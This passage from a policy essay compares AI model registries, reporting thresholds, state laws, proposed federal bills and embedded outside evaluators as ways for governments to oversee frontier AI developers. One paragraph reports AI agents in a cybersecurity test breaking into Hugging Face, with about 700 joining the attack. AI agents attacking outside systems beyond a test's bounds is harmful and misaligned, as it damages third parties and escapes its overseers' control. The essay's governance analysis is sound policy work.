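Officials could therefore have compared a list of models with a list of the machines able to train them. If the owner of a large cluster had reported no model, officials would have had reason to call. Comparing EPA's lists produced many false alarms, but there are far fewer giant clusters than ammonia tanks, so there would probably have been fewer mismatches to check.

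California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

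Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

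### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If a registry required an entry only at release, the model could have gone unregistered for those seven months. Companies may also keep a model permanently for their own researchers, in which case the customers who are supposed to insist on registration would never encounter it.

Such a model can harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Blycha and colleagues note that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Officials would not have learned from a list of released products that the test was under way.

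| Rule | What triggers a report | What officials learn about a model that only its developer uses |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | Selling or using a system for a listed purpose, or testing it under real conditions | Nothing, unless the developer uses or tests it for a listed purpose |
| EU notice for large models | Passing 10²⁵ training calculations | Possibly nothing, because of the exemption for purely internal processes |
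| China's filing rules | Offering the service to the public | Nothing |
| US order, revoked in 2025 | Training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Training plans, security measures and test results |
| California's law | Release, serious incidents, and a regular schedule for internal risks | Summaries of risk assessments |
| MONITOR Act, proposed | Asking for approval to release a model | Nothing from the release check itself |
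| SAFE AI Act, draft | None needed, because evaluators work inside the company | Whatever the evaluators' access allows |

California's law is the only American one in force that routinely requires companies to report on internal use, and it requires a company to submit a summary of its own assessment. The revoked order covered more. A better rule would require developers to file a short entry when training begins, giving their name, the planned compute, the location and an emergency contact. They would add test results when their staff first used the model for real work and again before release.

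### Costs, secrets and reports that nobody reads

Industry usually objects that a registry would be a burden, and this objection is much stronger for agents than for the largest models. Europe abandoned its data-protection registers partly because of the paperwork, but those covered organizations of every kind. A registry of the largest models would cover only a few companies, which already keep most of the information. If agents had to be registered, the insurer's staff would have to report changes to 40 agents that they can rebuild in an afternoon, and the entries would soon be wrong.

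Hadfield and colleagues would keep the registry confidential to protect trade secrets, but this would also exclude people who find mistakes, such as the reporters who noticed Boeing's chromium error. McKernon and colleagues would let the public learn only whether a model was registered. Without helping competitors, the government could also publish when each entry was made and last updated, so that outsiders could at least spot neglected entries.

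A confidential registry would be a target for theft. McKernon and colleagues propose that it describe developers' hardware, their security measures and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, all of which would interest a hostile government. In 2024, the agency that ran CFATS, the US program for securing chemicals that terrorists might use, told companies that a hacker had broken into its reporting system that January and might have accessed their security plans. It found no evidence that the hacker had copied any data. A registry could reduce the risk by recording only that a test report exists and who holds it, and inspectors would then read the report at the company.

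The thresholds would also date quickly. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ calculations with about a ninth as many, which is well below the threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

McKernon and colleagues expect officials to keep revising the compute thresholds, but a changed rule can make a list much longer without much change in what anyone does, as happened at NASA. If the registry stores each model's actual compute, officials can at least apply a new threshold to old entries, so that counts from before and after the change are comparable.

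No threshold would help much with fine-tunes of openly released models. Anyone can download one of these models and train away its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that once a model is open, nobody can withdraw access to it. Officials would know which open models existed and how capable they were, but not who had changed them. Few developers on Hugging Face say which model theirs was built from, and people with something to hide would be even less likely to.

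Reports may also be false or go unread. For years, nobody checked the distances that chemical sites reported, and few of the local planners whom GAO interviewed could see the data. Officials are less likely to neglect a short registry, but they still could. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself so that its staff learn about AI, which would help only if they stay. The IRS stopped its quality reviews after losing the people who did them. A law could require officials to answer each new entry within a fixed time by accepting it, asking a question or arranging a visit, and Congress could then count the answers.

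### A registry or a right to inspect

A government could let companies keep their own AI inventories and give inspectors the right to read them. These inventories would contain far more detail than a registry, including unreleased models. Inspectors could compare the entries with logs and question the people named in the inventory. But they would have to know which companies to visit. Europe's data protection authorities have this problem with records they can read only on request.

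Since July 2026, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, has been able to enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. According to the text given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including the insurer's recruitment software if its vendor bought the underlying model from another company.

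Two American companies have voluntarily given access to outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

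These assessors could find errors in a company's inventory that officials could not detect from a registry filing alone. If METR's staff learned of a model that was missing from Anthropic's internal list, or saw a team use one in a way its entry didn't mention, they would have direct evidence that the inventory was incomplete or inaccurate.

Assessors have less power than bank examiners. Supervisors can restrict a bank's models even if the bank objects, whereas assessors can only publish their findings, and they depend on agreements that the company chose to sign. A developer that wanted to hide something could decline to sign one. The SAFE AI Act draft would give government evaluators a legal basis for their work, and the proposed regulator could act on what they found.

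For the largest developers, a government would do best to combine a short registry, triggered by training, with a legal right to read each company's inventory and test it on the spot. Officials could use the registry to decide which companies to visit, instead of depending on news reports and whistleblowers to learn of developers they had never heard of. Inspections would let them check whether the entries were true, which would avoid the weakness of the unverified chemical reports.

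If an ordinary firm like the insurer sent the government all 57 of its records, this would add work but very little oversight. Letting the insurance supervisor ask for the inventory, pick the claims agent, and read 50 refused claims to check whether anyone had really reviewed them would be more useful. A public database entry makes sense for the few uses, such as ranking job applicants, where people outside the firm need to know that a system exists before they can complain about it.
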